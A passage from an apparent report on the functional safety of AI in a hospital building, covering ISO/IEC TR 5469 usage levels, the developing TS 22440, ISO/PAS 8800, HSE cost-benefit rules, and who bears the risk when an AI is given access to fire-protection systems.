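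The report offers no solution for Class III AI at levels A1 to C. At level D, the owner can apply the existing methods to any class of AI. Under the report, the owner can therefore use a Class III model only by separating it from the safety function. The hospital has a practical reason to keep the domains separate, because joining them would move the model from level D to a level where the report offers no way to approve it.

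Owners may claim level D too readily. Flehmig and colleagues assign their hydrogen forecaster to level D because the emergency shutdown works independently, but level C seems to fit better. The forecaster is meant to help operators avoid shutdowns, and the report's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Similarly, an AI that lets the pressure in the tower's boiler reach its limit more often gives the cut-out more chances to fail, even if it can't interfere with the cut-out.

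ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, says the requirements are meant to be used with existing functional-safety standards. ISO and IEC closed the comment period for a committee draft of the examples on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

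The car industry has moved faster. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that complements existing car safety standards. It recommends that engineers define the range of inputs an AI will meet and update its safety requirements when they find weaknesses in operation. A building owner could use the same method, although the specification doesn't cover buildings.

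Until TS 22440 is ready, a hospital learns very little from a supplier's claim that its AI "complies with ISO/IEC TR 5469". The hospital should ask which usage level the supplier claims, what keeps the AI at that level, and who checked it. The advice from CISA and its partners against using language models for safety decisions still applies.

### Who bears the loss?

The owner keeps the savings from joining domains, while patients, staff and insurers bear much of the added risk. Suppose the hospital has fire insurance and would pay only the first $1 million of a loss. Access to the fire alarm then adds 0.01 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $500 a year, to the hospital's expected losses. The hospital still gains $19,500 a year, but everyone else's expected losses rise by $49,500.

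An insurer can raise the premium if it finds out about the permission, but a patient has no similar way to respond and may not be conscious when the ambulance arrives at the tower. The supplier's contract may limit what the supplier has to pay.

HSE describes the same problem in rented homes. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, a risk that many people would ignore. But some landlords saved money by skipping simple safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced the danger. HSE responded with firm enforcement even though the average risk was low.

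The rules for cost-benefit analysis can correct part of this. Under HSE's rules, an owner may count only its own costs but must count a safety measure's benefits to everyone, including workers and the public. The hospital would therefore have to count the full $50,000, whatever its insurance covers. The presence of patients can also justify a higher disproportion factor. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, suggested this for chemical sites near hospitals, because patients are harder to evacuate and more vulnerable to harm.

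The incentive is worse because a failure may not happen for decades. The extra chance that the fire protection fails in a serious fire is 0.0005 a year, or about 1% over 20 years, so a manager who approves the permission and stays that long has about a 99% chance of seeing only the savings. According to Lee, pressure from boards and investors to adopt AI also shortens testing and reduces scrutiny of new suppliers.

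The hospital can separate the decision from the savings by giving its fire safety officer a veto over any permission that affects fire protection, and a budget that doesn't depend on what the AI saves. The hospital could also report each such permission to its insurer and the fire authority before it takes effect, so that the people who would pay for a failure or fight the fire can object.
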